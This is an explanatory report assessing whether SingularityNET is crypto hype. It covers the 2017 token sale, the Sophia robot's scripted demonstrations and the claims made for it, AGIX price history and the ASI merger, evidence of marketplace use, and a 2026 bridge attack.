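# Criticism of SingularityNET as crypto hype rather than serious AGI research

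## What SingularityNET promised and what its critics allege

SingularityNET runs an online marketplace for artificial intelligence services, where buyers pay in a crypto token. A token is a tradable unit on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly so that none can rewrite it alone. The American AI researcher Ben Goertzel founded SingularityNET in 2017 with the roboticist David Hanson and the entrepreneur Simone Giacomelli. Its long-term aim is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and reason across the range of tasks people can. SingularityNET first sold its token, AGIX, under the ticker AGI. Critics say that publicity and token trading have outpaced progress on both the marketplace and the research, and that the project is crypto hype.

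Goertzel was working on AGI before Bitcoin existed. He earned a doctorate in mathematics in 1990, published a book called *Artificial General Intelligence* in 2005, and became a leading developer of OpenCog, an open-source framework for building general AI. In 2017 he was also chief scientist of Hanson Robotics, whose humanoid robot Sophia appeared with him at SingularityNET launch events. That year he told CNBC that SingularityNET would be "a decentralized, open market for AIs in the cloud", as Lee reported in *This company wants to grow AI by using blockchain*. Any developer could add a program to the market, and robots like Sophia, or any other software, could then use it for a fee.

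### From a market to AGI

In Verdict AI's *Hanson Robotics bringing AI development to the masses*, Goertzel argued that existing AI programs are narrow, with one playing Go, another driving a car and another checking for credit-card fraud, and that the next step was to bring them together. SingularityNET's market was meant to do this by letting programs subcontract work to one another. In *An Overview of Blockchain Integration with Robotics and Artificial Intelligence*, Lopes and Alexandre (2018) give the example of a customer who pays for a program that finds profanity in news stories in one language. When a story arrives in another language, the program sends a request to a translation service, and the translation fee comes out of the program's earnings. Lopes and Alexandre write that a network with enough services would become "some sort of AGI".

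Goertzel told Bitcoin Magazine, in *Creating a Blockchain-Based Network of Interoperable Artificial Intelligences*, that an AGI could "emerge" from the combination of many people and many programs on the platform. He added that basic work on algorithms for reasoning, learning and memory would still be needed, and that the platform would give such work a setting where it could quickly have an effect.

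That concession matters because a market that routes jobs can handle any task that a listed service, or a chain of them, can do. A general intelligence has to learn tasks that no listed service covers. Something on the network must therefore do that learning, and it is not obvious that trade between narrow programs would. The marketplace could thrive without producing AGI, and Goertzel's research could succeed without the marketplace, so we can infer little about one from evidence about the other.

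### How a purchase works

To sell access to a model on their own server, for example one that translates text, a developer enters the service in SingularityNET's registry, an Ethereum smart contract (a program that is stored on a blockchain and runs automatically). The entry on the chain is short, and details such as the server's address are kept in a peer-to-peer file store, according to SingularityNET's documentation wiki. Buyers can search the registry by organization, service name or tag, according to SingularityNET's contract repository. The developer also runs a small program, the daemon, beside the model. The notes to SingularityNET's *snet-daemon* (2019) describe it as an adapter for services not otherwise built to work with the platform.

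The buyer moves tokens into an escrow contract and then opens a payment channel to the provider. Opening the channel sets aside a sum, say 100 units, that the buyer cannot take back before an expiry date. If each call costs 1 unit, the buyer sends a signed message with the first request that lets the provider collect 1 unit. The message with the second request raises the total to 2. These messages pass directly between the two parties because a blockchain transaction for every call would be slow and expensive. The daemon checks that the signature is genuine, that the total has risen by the right price, and that the channel holds enough money and is not about to expire. It then passes the request to the model on the provider's server, and the answer goes back to the buyer. To get paid, the provider submits the latest signed message to the escrow contract, which releases 2 units and leaves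 98. After the expiry date, the buyer can recover whatever remains.

No step in this sequence tests the AI's answer. The escrow contract checks the buyer's signature, which is given before the work begins. The AI runs off-chain, on ordinary servers, so the blockchain does not check the computation. Mafrur (2025), in *AI-Based Crypto Tokens*, a review of the leading projects by a finance academic at Macquarie University, points out that a provider could misreport a result or take the money and do nothing. He argues that escrow and reputation systems reduce that risk but cannot guarantee correct output. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey of the field, call the missing property computational integrity, meaning assurance that an output came from running the stated program on the stated input. That assurance can come from secure hardware or cryptographic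 proofs, but not from an ordinary payment contract.

The practical damage is limited because the buyer authorizes one call's price at a time. A buyer who gets useless results can stop signing and wait to recover the rest of the deposit. But the buyer still has to trust the provider, much as the customer of any cloud service does. The blockchain adds a public listing and a way to pay without a company in the middle. Mafrur argues that many AI-token projects copy the structure of centralized services and add token payment and voting, with little new value for the user.

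### The December 2017 token sale

SingularityNET raised money for the platform through an initial coin offering (ICO), a public sale of new tokens to fund a project, often before its product exists. Goertzel told Bitcoin Magazine that the company would be competing with Google and Facebook and that a "war chest" would help. At the time, the company planned to deploy the full platform in 2018.

SingularityNET's token sale took less than a minute and raised $36 million, the maximum set in advance, according to the company's 22 December press release, carried in FinSMEs' *SingularityNET Raises $36 Million in 60 Seconds to Build Next Generation AI* (2017). More than 20,000 people had registered, asking for $361 million worth of tokens, and identity and money-laundering checks cut the pool to 5,000. The $361 million counts what people signed up to buy, which is a weaker measure of demand than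 what they paid. Giacomelli presented the cap as restraint, saying that it would have been irresponsible to over-capitalize the project, and by the company's figures it did turn away nine-tenths of the amount requested.

Goertzel called the result "powerful evidence that SingularityNET is an idea whose time has come". It was evidence of demand for the token, but it could not be evidence of demand for the service, which was unfinished. After the sale, SingularityNET's developers were still warning on their wiki that the design was unstable, and a beta version was not due until February 2019, fourteen months after the money came in.

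Buyers received tokens that they could spend on AI services once these existed and that carried votes on some decisions, but they received no shares or claim on profits. The industry analyst Bowles notes in *Blockchain Isn’t Enough to Get Me Excited About AGI-ICOs* that an ICO buyer holds no equity "in any conventional sense of the word". He also quotes Jay Clayton, then chairman of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, who said in June 2018 that a token sold to fund a venture, with the prospect of a return on resale, is a security. In a September 2018 notice that Bowles reproduces, however, SingularityNET called speculative trading contrary to the spirit of the project and asked holders not to engage in it. Exchanges were already listing the token by then, and selling it was the only way for a holder with no use for AI services to get money out.

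The ICO accounted for half of all the tokens. CoinMarketCap, a price-tracking site, lists the other half as 18% for the core team, 8% for the SingularityNET foundation, 20% for incentives to developers and partners, and 4% for security bounties. The team's share gave it a direct interest in the token's price. Start-up founders also have an interest in their company's value, but they can rarely sell their shares on an open market before the product works. The team's tokens vested over time, which limited how early they could be sold.

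### The accusation in parts

Before SingularityNET's public sale, Bitcoin Magazine was already quoting *Wired*'s description of it as "the most tech-hype idea of the year". As an insult, "hype" is too loose to test, but it becomes testable if it means claims that exceed the evidence available when someone makes them. The company made such a claim in the December 2017 press release, where it called SingularityNET the "first and only platform for coordinating global AI resources at scale", in the present tense, while the platform was still under development. In the same release, it described AGI as "a long term goal", an ambition that a reader may find far-fetched without having been misled.

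Hype in this sense differs from fraud, which requires deliberate deception for gain, because people can exaggerate sincerely, and enthusiasts often do. It also differs from commercial failure, since a company may describe its product accurately and still find no buyers. Backing a research method that most of the field has abandoned is not hype either, so long as the researchers are honest about how far the method has got. Critics of SingularityNET sometimes confuse these charges, but evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

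Critics allege that SingularityNET's publicity overstated what its systems could do, that the token's price did not come from use of the product, and that the research results are thin compared with the claims made for them. They infer that fundraising explains the project better than research does.

Strong evidence for the premise about publicity would be a claim about present abilities that goes beyond what a demonstration or technical description shows. Prompt disclosure of the limits to the same audience would count against the premise. Journalists can compare what people said with what they showed, but few can judge whether an unusual design might eventually work. Machine learning researchers can judge that better, but they have their own methods to defend, and some work for the companies that Goertzel set out to challenge. Even academics who write a neutral review may have competing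 interests. Lopes and Alexandre, who remark that SingularityNET had "overwhelmed the media with monumental ideas and objectives", received part of their funding from the foundation behind Tezos, another blockchain.

The premise about price is easier to check than it looks, because the blockchain publicly records each time a provider collects its fees, though not individual calls to a service. Small fees alongside a token price that rose and fell with the crypto market would support the premise, while growing payments from outside customers, with the price following them, would weaken it. Crypto critics can check this because they read contracts and ledgers. Such reading has uncovered omissions by sellers before. Cohney, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Coin-Operated Capitalism*, found ICO issuers with undisclosed code that allowed changes to how their projects were governed, though this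 is not evidence about SingularityNET's own contracts. Finance academics such as Mafrur, who describes usage of these marketplaces as modest, can examine whether a token's design ties its value to demand for the service. Neither group has special authority to judge the quality of the AI research. A price based on expectation is also not enough to show hype, since shares in young companies trade on expectation too.

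AI researchers are best placed to assess SingularityNET's research output. Results on tests that outsiders recognize, software that other groups adopt, or progress on tasks named in advance would all be evidence against the charge that this output is thin. A long run of plans, frameworks and announcements with little independent replication would support the charge. The output should be judged against what SingularityNET claimed, because critics would have no grounds to fault a small group for modest results if it had claimed little.

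Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion may not follow. A sincere researcher with an unpopular idea and no large backer may also sell tokens, and may oversell them. Goertzel's remarks after the sale fit either reading. In *SingularityNET’s Ben Goertzel has a grand vision for the future of AI*, he credited the people who had joined him and six months spent on publicity, raising money, designing the token and legal drafting, and was pleased to have "finally gotten some significant funding behind my AGI visions". Critics can point to how those six months were spent, and defenders to the word "finally", since he had been working on AGI for well over a decade.

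His earlier career makes it implausible that he pursues AGI because of the token. A narrower charge could still be true, that once the token existed, the need to support it shaped what the organization said and built. Testing that would require records of how much of the money went to research, whether the research continued when the token's price fell, and whether bold announcements clustered around token sales and mergers. Without such records, arguments about motive are weak. Bowles also warned in 2018 that if a venture of this kind fails, it may be hard to tell whether the technology or the financing was at fault.

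## The Sophia robot and the charge of overclaiming

Hanson Robotics first showed its humanoid robot Sophia in public in March 2016, more than a year before SingularityNET existed. By the end of 2017, the robot was the public face of SingularityNET's fundraising. In a caption to a photograph from that November's Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon, Human Rights Watch gives the robot's title as "Chief Humanoid, Hanson Robotics & SingularityNET". *SingularityNET is launching an ICO to help fund their blockchain-based AI platform* (Motley, 2017) reports that SingularityNET first announced its token sale through the robot at that conference.

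The two projects also shared the idea of a "robotic mind-cloud" that would supply intelligence to a large population of robots. *The DAO of Sophia* (Hanson, Goertzel and Lake, 2021) traces SingularityNET to May 2017, when Giacomelli visited Hanson Robotics in Hong Kong. Goertzel and Hanson already wanted to build the mind-cloud, and Giacomelli helped Goertzel work out how to do it on a blockchain. Verdict AI reported that whatever one robot learned would then be available to other robots and to phone apps.

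The publicity for the sale reduced this to an appeal to make Sophia smarter. Inverse's *Sophia the Robot is Crowdfunding AI 'Global Brain' to Make Herself Smarter* described a promotional video of the robot advertising SingularityNET. Futurism's *The World’s First Robot Citizen Needs Your Help to Become Smarter* cited the project's white paper, which said that Sophia would be one of the first agents on the network, offering its abilities to developers and using those of other programs. Futurism disclosed that the article's editors were cryptocurrency investors.

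### How Sophia worked in 2017

In a 2018 post on his website, Goertzel listed three systems that had controlled the robot. One was a "timeline editor", which played back a speech written in advance. Another was a chatbot that chose from a large set of template replies and sometimes added text it found online or generated at random. The last was OpenCog, which was still mostly at the research stage. He wrote that most public appearances had used the timeline editor or the chatbot.

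*Sophia Robot* (Riccio, 2021) gives an inside account of the chatbot. Riccio wrote characters for Hanson's robots from 2005 and was the company's creative director from 2018 to early 2019. The robot sent recorded speech to Google's servers, which returned it as unpunctuated text. Software searched the text for keywords and picked a reply, which writers had tagged with facial expressions. During the search, preprogrammed head and face movements made the robot appear to be thinking. If the search failed, the robot gave a default reply. The writers also gave the character a backstory as a young robot that was "still learning", so that audiences would forgive its mistakes. According to one of the writers, the system usually failed on sentences with several clauses.

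Riccio reports that about 90% of Sophia's early events followed scripts. For a graduation speech at the Rhode Island School of Design, he rehearsed an exchange with the college's president in which the robot asked when it could start as a student.

Goertzel gave journalists much the same description of Sophia in November 2017. In The Verge's *Sophia the robot’s co-creator says the bot may not be true AI*, he said that neural networks handled face tracking, emotion recognition and movement, while most of the dialogue came from a simple decision tree. "None of this is what I would call AGI," he said, though he called the robot's combination of perception, action and dialogue "absolutely cutting-edge". He told Quartz that the dialogue system's closest popular comparison was Siri, Apple's voice assistant. Experts who had read the robot's open-source code agreed with Quartz that it was best described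 as a chatbot with a face. Andrew Spielberg, a doctoral student at MIT, gave some support to Goertzel's claim about the combination, as he thought Sophia's main contribution was to make many human-like parts work together, although others had built each part better.

OpenCog had a small role. At a 2016 conference on AGI, it had driven some of Sophia's dialogue, using statistical models trained on the novels of Philip K. Dick. It had also led another Hanson robot, Han, through simple logical deductions, which Goertzel called "trivial" as logic and useful mainly as practice in connecting the systems. He wrote that OpenCog became a stable way to control the robots in real time only in 2018. So when SingularityNET was promoting its tokens in the autumn of 2017, the software most relevant to AGI was not yet ready to run Sophia dependably on stage.

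Sophia's performances cannot establish the quality of Goertzel's research, because audiences were mostly watching a script or a keyword chatbot. The robot's answers, whether clumsy or witty, gave almost no evidence about whether OpenCog was a promising design.

### Claims about the robot's abilities

When Hanson brought Sophia onto *The Tonight Show* in April 2017, the host, Jimmy Fallon, asked whether the robot was "basically alive". Hanson replied, "Oh yeah, she is basically alive," according to Quartz. Although Fallon had supplied the phrase and it was a comedy show, Hanson was the one who knew how the robot worked. His company also reposted Yakowicz's *Meet Sophia*, an article from the business magazine *Inc.*, on its own site. The article's headline describes a robot that "Looks, Thinks, and Talks Like a Human".

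Kriti Sharma, then vice president of AI at the software company Sage, was an early critic. In *We're All Getting Played by Sophia the Robot*, a commentary in *Fortune* on 27 October, Sharma and Cianciolo (2017) argued that giving AI a human platform misleads the public about what the technology is and can do. They also argued that robots should not pretend to be human at all, and that the spectacle draws attention away from useful work in areas such as health care and transport.

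Yann LeCun, then Facebook's head of AI research, criticised the robot more bluntly on 4 January 2018, responding on Twitter to a Business Insider interview with it. "This is to AI as prestidigitation is to real magic," he wrote, and he told the outlet that it was "complicit in this scam". Business Insider's *Facebook's AI boss described Sophia the robot as 'complete b------t'* printed the tweet with Goertzel's response. Someone writing as Sophia then tweeted that the robot was "a bit hurt" and did not pretend to be what it was not. This was a poor defence, since the tweet itself presented a person's words as the robot's. LeCun answered on Facebook on 17 January that the robot was a puppet with "zero understanding of what it says", and that the comments showed many people "being deceived". The Verge's *Facebook’s head of AI really hates Sophia the robot* reported that a Twitter user had asked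 in earnest whether the robot wrote its own tweets.

Goertzel told Business Insider that he had never claimed human-level intelligence for Sophia, and that Facebook and Google had not achieved it either. He objected to LeCun treating Facebook's narrow AI as real and Sophia's as fake, and attributed the hostility to jealousy. He also attacked Facebook for spreading Russian propaganda, which has no bearing on the robot. His point about narrow AI is fair in one respect, since everyone's AI was narrow in 2018. But LeCun's complaint was about presentation, and Sophia, unlike Facebook's software, was presented as a person with hurt feelings.

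In his interview with The Verge, Goertzel defended the illusion. He expected AGI within five to ten years, so he thought believing it had already arrived was a smaller error than believing it never would. He said that talk of inference trees means nothing to most people, whereas "a beautiful smiling robot face" gives them the feeling that AGI may be near. The argument is weak even if his forecast was right, because the public did not have to make either error. He could have told audiences what he told reporters, that AGI was close and that Sophia was not an example of it.

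Both men also defended Sophia as art. Hanson trained in film and animation and worked as a sculptor for Disney. When The Verge asked about "basically alive", Goertzel said that Hanson was an artist who wanted his sculptures to come alive, spoke from the heart and never said things just for marketing. He added that Hanson's robots were "fantastic works of art", whatever else they were. Hanson argued, in remarks Riccio quotes, that a character limited to what robots can do today could not show people what to aim for. He called Sophia "simultaneously real and a work of aspirational fiction". Hanson Robotics' official page for the robot describes it as partly a science fiction character and partly "real science". Riccio argues that judging Sophia by the standards of state-of-the-art AI misses the point, though he concedes that writing its lines undermines the claim that the AI is doing the work.

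The art defence would be a good answer to LeCun if audiences had known what kind of performance they were watching. Theatregoers know that actors have scripts, but Sophia could switch between script and chatbot during an event, and Riccio himself writes that an audience cannot know what a robot performer understands. Hanson and Goertzel were also promoting the robot as a platform for AI research, which makes it fair to judge Sophia by the technical standards that the art defence sets aside.

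Goertzel's candour with reporters counts against any charge of deliberate deception. Soon after the citizenship announcement, he published an explanation of Sophia's software in *H+ Magazine*, and he repeated it to several news outlets. This probably did not correct the impression left by the stage shows, because most people who saw Sophia on a talk show would never read a technology site's interview with the chief scientist. In his 2018 post, Goertzel asked whether posting clear information online was enough, or whether Sophia's makers had a duty to do more, but he called such questions "somewhat peripheral" and moved on. He also told Business Insider that people want to relate to Sophia as a character even after someone tells them that it does not understand, and if he was right, a later correction would have little effect.

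The confusion lasted for years in some places. In July 2023, several prominent outlets reported that AI would not endanger humanity, based on answers from Sophia and other humanoid robots at a United Nations conference in Geneva (Knight 2023). We cannot tell from these reports or from the puzzled Twitter user how common the misunderstanding was. Still, the presenter could easily have corrected it by telling the audience which lines people had written. If hype means claims that go beyond the evidence, Hanson's "basically alive" was hype. Goertzel described the software mostly accurately, but he was content to benefit from an impression he knew was false.

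### The Saudi citizenship

On 25 October 2017, at an investment conference in Riyadh, the Saudi government announced that it had made Sophia a citizen. Joanna Bryson, who researched AI ethics at the University of Bath, called this "obviously bullshit" in The Verge's *Pretending to give a robot citizenship helps no one* (2017). She asked how it would affect people to think they could buy a citizen and switch it off. She also argued that legal personhood for AI would work like corporate personhood and let companies push their legal and tax liabilities onto a machine. Other critics pointed out that Saudi women had only just won the right to drive. Beth Singler, a researcher at Cambridge, was more relaxed. She expected debates about robot rights anyway, since it would be easy to program a robot to ask for rights.

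Goertzel disagreed strongly with Bryson. He told The Verge that the robot's citizenship seemed to go along with increases in human rights in Saudi Arabia, and cited the decision to let women drive. The similar timing is no reason to think that one helped the other. A year later, in The Next Web's *When you wish upon an algorithm* (2018), he said the citizenship had not been his decision and nobody had discussed it with him beforehand, although it had started interesting conversations. By then he and SingularityNET were discussing a citizenship program for AI with the government of Malta.

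According to Riccio, the announcement also caught Hanson off guard, and the women who wrote Sophia's lines lobbied the company to give the citizenship back. The company kept it, and Riccio suspects it was hoping for Saudi investment, because on the same day the Saudi government had announced Neom, a $500 billion development with a large role for robots. He did not rejoin the company until 2018, so his account of those weeks is probably second-hand.

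The citizenship never had a defined legal meaning. It was plainly a stunt, but on this evidence the Saudi government staged it. Hanson and Goertzel are open to criticism for how they used it afterwards. Journalists covering the token sale were soon calling Sophia the first robot citizen, and Hanson and Goertzel were still using the title in 2021.

### Using the robot to sell tokens

Sophia matters to the case against SingularityNET mainly because of the token sale, although Sharma, Bryson and LeCun did not mention tokens in these criticisms. The robot had advertised the network, and the sale's publicity suggested that buying tokens would improve it. Months after the sale, in his 2018 post, Goertzel wrote that the work of integrating OpenCog with Sophia did not yet "involve SingularityNET extensively", but soon would.

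The white paper had described Sophia's role on the network in the future tense, so the claim was a forecast rather than a false report. But it left out the hard part, since the marketplace could not help Sophia understand what people said until somebody built a program that could understand them.

Goertzel was open with The Verge about why a start-up would want a famous robot. "What does a startup get out of having massive international publicity?" he asked. "This is obvious." He said AI talent and interest were flowing to the big technology companies, and Sophia drew attention that brought in funding.

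However, much of Sophia's publicity had nothing to do with tokens. According to figures Riccio attributes to Hanson, Hanson Robotics earned $30,000 to $50,000 for an appearance and $200,000 to $350,000 for a commercial, so it had good reason to promote the robot whether or not SingularityNET existed. It is also unclear how many people bought tokens because of Sophia, since other token sales at the time were attracting buyers without a robot to promote them.

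### SophiaDAO and the later connection

The two organizations kept working together after the sale. By 2021 Hanson Robotics had a joint venture with a SingularityNET spin-off to build Grace, a humanoid robot for health care and elder care. Hanson and colleagues described Grace's software as designed for the SingularityNET platform, which is again a statement of intent.

In the same article, published in March 2021, they proposed SophiaDAO. A DAO, or decentralized autonomous organization, is a body whose rules run as smart contracts and whose members usually vote with tokens. SophiaDAO would act as Sophia's guardian and begin as an ordinary nonprofit foundation. Imran (2021), who was working on the plan, explains that three groups would each hold a third of the votes: a select set of guardians, the developers and teachers, and the Friends of Sophia, which anyone could join. The Friends would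 vote roughly in proportion to their holdings of a new SOPHIA token. Later, all the human members would control the organization together. Finally, once the members and their appointed experts judged that Sophia had reached human level on tests of intelligence, sentience and consciousness, the robot would receive a majority of the tokens.

The plan was candid in treating Sophia as lacking human-level intelligence. But there is no agreed test for consciousness, and the people judging the results would have joined because they wanted the robot to succeed. Giving Sophia the votes too early would in practice hand control to whoever ran its software. Goertzel had described that danger to The Verge in 2017, imagining someone swinging an election with robots programmed to vote alike.

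Imran wrote that a full DAO was still a few years away. In the same month, Hanson Robotics released a collection of digital artworks under Sophia's name as NFTs, which are blockchain certificates of ownership. NFT Culture's *Sophia the Robot “Evolving Herstory” dropping on Nifty Gateway*, an announcement of another such sale, called SophiaDAO a collaboration between Hanson Robotics and SingularityNET and promised the proceeds to the robot's development and educational outreach. It described the DAO as a network for community, transactions and "game quests", a role quite different from that of a legal guardian.

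More recent signs of a connection are slight. A 2023 speaker biography from Rhodes House still listed SingularityNET among the partners in research using Sophia. Hanson Robotics (2025) reposted its 2021 SophiaDAO vision statement on its website that September, but this is weak evidence that SophiaDAO was active in 2025 or 2026. Goertzel's role at Hanson Robotics has shrunk. Coruzant's *Dr. Ben Goertzel*, an undated biography, lists him as the company's chief science advisor and says he formerly led the team behind Sophia's AI.

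## The token's price and the use of the marketplace

Critics of SingularityNET say that the price of AGIX has had little to do with anyone using the marketplace. Checking this means comparing the price with what the product could do at the time and looking for evidence that people were paying for AI services. Evidence of use is much scarcer than price data, which is easy to find, though the sites that track prices sometimes disagree.

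### The price from 2018 to 2024

AGIX reached $1.86 on 20 January 2018, according to the price tracker Coinlive. If the ICO sold half of an original one billion tokens, buyers had paid about 7 cents each, and the price had risen roughly 26-fold in a month. The product can't explain this rise, because the platform was still under development. Crypto prices overall were close to a peak.

Coinpaprika's *Singularity NET (AGIX) Metrics* gives the same high. CoinGecko's *SingularityNET AGIX Price* instead lists a record of $1.46 from March 2024. Trackers average prices across different sets of exchanges, which may explain the difference.

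By 13 March 2020, during the market panic at the start of the pandemic, AGIX had fallen to $0.0075, more than 99% below its 2018 high. The marketplace's beta was due in February 2019, partway through that fall. If use had been driving the price, we would expect the price to have been low while the marketplace was only a plan and to have risen as it came closer to working.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and AI-themed tokens jumped. Mafrur cites research that found large "abnormal returns" on these tokens, meaning gains beyond what the wider market's movements would predict, with peaks above 41% within two weeks. That figure is for a group of tokens, not AGIX alone. AGIX rose from about 28 cents in May 2023 to 97 cents a year later, based on the price and one-year change in Alternative.me's *SingularityNET (AGI)*.

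ChatGPT, which set off the jump, belonged to another company and did not run on SingularityNET. It arguably both helped and hurt the marketplace, because it made more people want AI services but could also translate and summarize text, the kinds of service that developers would hope to sell on a market of narrow programs. Investors may have had good reasons to expect more demand for AI in general. But most of the tokens in the research Mafrur cites rose significantly, even though the projects behind such tokens do very different things. This suggests that buyers were responding more to the AI theme than to any one product.

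SingularityNET's token, AGIX, reached its high of $1.46 on 10 March 2024. Later that month, SingularityNET announced that it would merge its token with those of Fetch.ai, which builds software agents that trade and negotiate for their owners, and Ocean Protocol, which runs a market for data. The three called their group the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance. Holders of AGIX and Ocean's token, OCEAN, would swap them for Fetch.ai's token, FET, which would later become a new token called ASI. FET reached its own record of $3.47 on 28 March, according to CoinMarketCap's *Artificial Superintelligence Alliance price*.

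Mafrur, who is otherwise critical of these projects, calls the merger a sign that decentralized AI was maturing. A common token could eventually help customers if it let them combine one project's data with another's agents and services. But the token swap did not in itself integrate the projects' products or improve the AI services sold on the marketplace. In late 2026 the shared token was still trading as FET.

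### The price after the merger

Since the merger, the AGIX quoted on price sites has been only what holders have not converted to FET. In May 2024, 1.28 billion AGIX were in circulation, and $137 million worth changed hands in a day. By mid-2026, CoinGecko counted 243 million, with daily trading of $3,204 and a price of about 8 cents. Each AGIX converts to about 0.43 FET, and on Coinpaprika's figures from spring 2026 it cost about 44% as much as FET, so its price reflected little more than its conversion value.

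FET's price therefore better shows how most of the original holders have done. FET was trading at about 12 cents in late 2026, some 96% below its record, according to CoinGecko's *Artificial Superintelligence Alliance FET Price*. Someone who bought one AGIX at the March 2024 high and converted it to FET would have had about 5 cents left. But FET's price also reflects what investors think of Fetch.ai, so it doesn't measure their opinion of SingularityNET alone.

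Some price sites have not updated their AGIX figures to reflect the merger. In late 2026, CoinMarketCap's *SingularityNET price* valued AGIX at 59 cents a token and $719 million in total, with no trading to support either figure. Johansen (2026), in *SingularityNET (AGIX) Hits 24-Hour Trading Volume of $121.83 Thousand*, gave a more plausible price of 7.2 cents for 13 September, but calculated a total value of $87 million from 1.21 billion tokens, apparently a count from before most holders converted. Such totals are therefore poor evidence of how the market values SingularityNET, whether they are quoted to praise it or to mock it.

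### Why price says little about use

Even an accurate price would be a poor measure of use, because the same token can pay for many purchases. The following figures are illustrative and are not estimates for SingularityNET. Suppose that buyers spend $1 million a year on AI services. Providers sell the tokens they earn, new buyers pick them up, and each token pays for something ten times in the year. The value of tokens needed for payments is the yearly spending divided by the number of times each token changes hands:

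$1,000,000 ÷ 10 = $100,000

If spending on the marketplace doubled and tokens also changed hands twice as fast, payments would still need only $100,000 worth of tokens, so the growth need not affect the token's price.

All the AGIX in circulation on 8 May 2024 was worth $1.25 billion. If each token were used for ten payments a year, customers would have had to spend $12.5 billion a year on AI services to need that many tokens. Ten may be too high for SingularityNET, since a buyer's deposit sits in escrow until the provider collects it. But even at one payment per token, customers would have had to spend $1.25 billion a year, and Mafrur still described usage as "modest" in 2025. Payments for AI services can therefore explain very little of the token's value at that time.

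People had other reasons to hold AGIX. In 2020, SingularityNET introduced staking, which lets holders lock up tokens to earn more, and a system for voting on changes to the network. Some holders may also have expected the marketplace to grow. SingularityNET designed the token on the theory that more services would increase demand for it, which would attract more developers. That theory may still be right, but the sum shows that the effect on price could be very small even if the marketplace did well.

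If the token's price does not show how much use the marketplace gets, critics cannot treat the 96% fall in price as evidence that people have stopped using the marketplace.

The token's price affected how much money the organization had, since Goertzel's "war chest" could shrink quickly if it was held in tokens. If the SingularityNET foundation had kept its original 8% of the tokens (about 80 million), that holding would have been worth roughly $600,000 at the March 2020 low and $117 million at the March 2024 high.

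### Evidence of use

Mafrur credits SingularityNET and Ocean with significant progress on infrastructure but finds their overall traction limited. He writes that many of their services and datasets do not differ meaningfully from what people can already get through ordinary web services or from public collections such as Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

Mafrur attributes much of this to a problem common to new marketplaces, where developers wait for customers and customers wait for good services. SingularityNET also has to compete with free models and with large cloud companies that offer free trials and business support. Its customers usually have to set up a crypto wallet and buy tokens before they can use anything, and they still have to trust the provider because the AI runs off-chain. He concludes that the advantages of decentralization have persuaded few people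 beyond early adopters and those who already believe in the idea.

Elsewhere in the same review, however, he says that SingularityNET's adoption has been "gradual yet steadily expanding", with uses in medical research, translation, robotics and finance. The two descriptions are compatible, since a small number can grow steadily, but he supports neither with a count of customers, paid calls or revenue. His notable examples are Rejuve, which studies aging, and NuNet, which is building a network for sharing computing power. Both are SingularityNET spin-offs, so they are little evidence of demand from outside customers.

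The escrow contract's public record of the fees that providers collect would be a better source. An analyst could add up each month's fees and count the separate buyers, excluding addresses that belong to SingularityNET and its spin-offs because payments within the group are not outside demand. Each fee would have to be converted to dollars at that day's price, since one AGIX was worth almost 200 times as much in March 2024 as in March 2020.

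Other apparent measures of usage could mislead. A list of services shows only what is for sale. Buyers can deposit tokens in escrow and later withdraw them without buying anything. Token trading is also a weak measure, because most of it may be unrelated to AI services, and customers who already own tokens can buy a service without trading. Even the escrow record would miss customers who paid SingularityNET another way, such as under an ordinary business contract.

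Until someone provides figures of this kind, "modest" is an informed reviewer's judgment, and critics cannot conclude from it that nobody uses the marketplace. Defenders have no better grounds for relying on "steadily expanding". SingularityNET can best settle the matter because it knows which addresses are its own.

### Ocean's exit from the alliance

Ocean left the alliance on 9 October 2025. It withdrew its directors and said that exchanges that had delisted OCEAN could consider relisting it. The board of the Superintelligence Alliance, the company behind the merger, responded that Ocean appeared to have broken its contractual obligations to Fetch.ai and SingularityNET. The dispute was mainly between Ocean and Fetch.ai, but the board treated SingularityNET as an injured party. The board called its view preliminary and was still taking legal advice. Ocean's directors had just left, so the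 statement gives only one side's account.

While it waited for answers from Ocean, the board suspended the software that converted tokens to FET. It was also asking lawyers whether the community could decide what to do with 110 million FET that had not yet been used for conversions. One option was to burn, or permanently destroy, them to reduce the supply. People who burn tokens usually hope that this will support the price.

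The board listed the fall in the token's price among the harms Ocean had done to the alliance's community. That fits poorly with SingularityNET's 2018 notice asking holders not to speculate. The alliance is separate from SingularityNET, and a partner's sudden exit could hurt people who had never planned to trade. Still, a community that wanted tokens only to pay for AI services would have much less reason to worry about the price, because providers could charge more tokens when each was worth less.

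### The September 2026 attack

On the weekend of 19 and 20 September 2026, one attacker hit Fetch.ai, NuNet and SingularityNET. Much of the damage came through bridges, which are programs that move tokens between blockchains. AGIX exists on the Ethereum and Cardano blockchains. A typical bridge locks or destroys tokens on the first chain, and its operator signs a message confirming this. A contract on the second chain then checks the signature and issues the same number of new tokens. The contract cannot check the first chain itself, so anyone who can produce a valid signature can create tokens without giving any up.

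This seems to be what happened at SingularityNET. According to Rekt, a site that covers crypto thefts, the attacker got into SingularityNET's cloud infrastructure, and valid bridge signatures authorized the new tokens. The attacker either had the signing keys or had reached a system that could use them.

Toon (2026), in *$2M stolen in triple attack on Fetch.ai, NuNet, and SingularityNET*, reports further details from an investigation by the blockchain data firm Bitquery. The attacker took 8.7 million genuine FET from Fetch.ai's bridge and created 400 million of NuNet's tokens. Hours later, the attacker used SingularityNET's bridge to issue 900 million AGIX and 500 million each of two other projects' tokens. The attacker made about $2.25 million across Fetch.ai, NuNet and SingularityNET. More than half came from selling the FET, while the counterfeit tokens together brought in only about $420,000,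 including $30 for one batch of 500 million.

The attacker also emptied 16 wallets, four of which Bitquery had previously labeled as belonging to SingularityNET or NuNet staff, and took $289,575 from a payroll contract. White says in *Single attacker steals $2.25 million from three crypto projects* that this suggests significant access to all three companies' systems. That may be right, but the labels link only four of the wallets to staff, and none of those four to Fetch.ai.

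The security firm PeckShield reported 260 million counterfeit AGIX in an alert on 20 September, the day of the attack, while Bitquery's total was 900 million. Neither firm explains the difference, but PeckShield counted only tokens on Ethereum that day, so it probably missed tokens issued later or on another chain. Its count for one of the other tokens, WMTx, was also much lower than Bitquery's, at 54 million against 500 million, which makes missed tokens a more likely explanation than a simple error in the AGIX figure.

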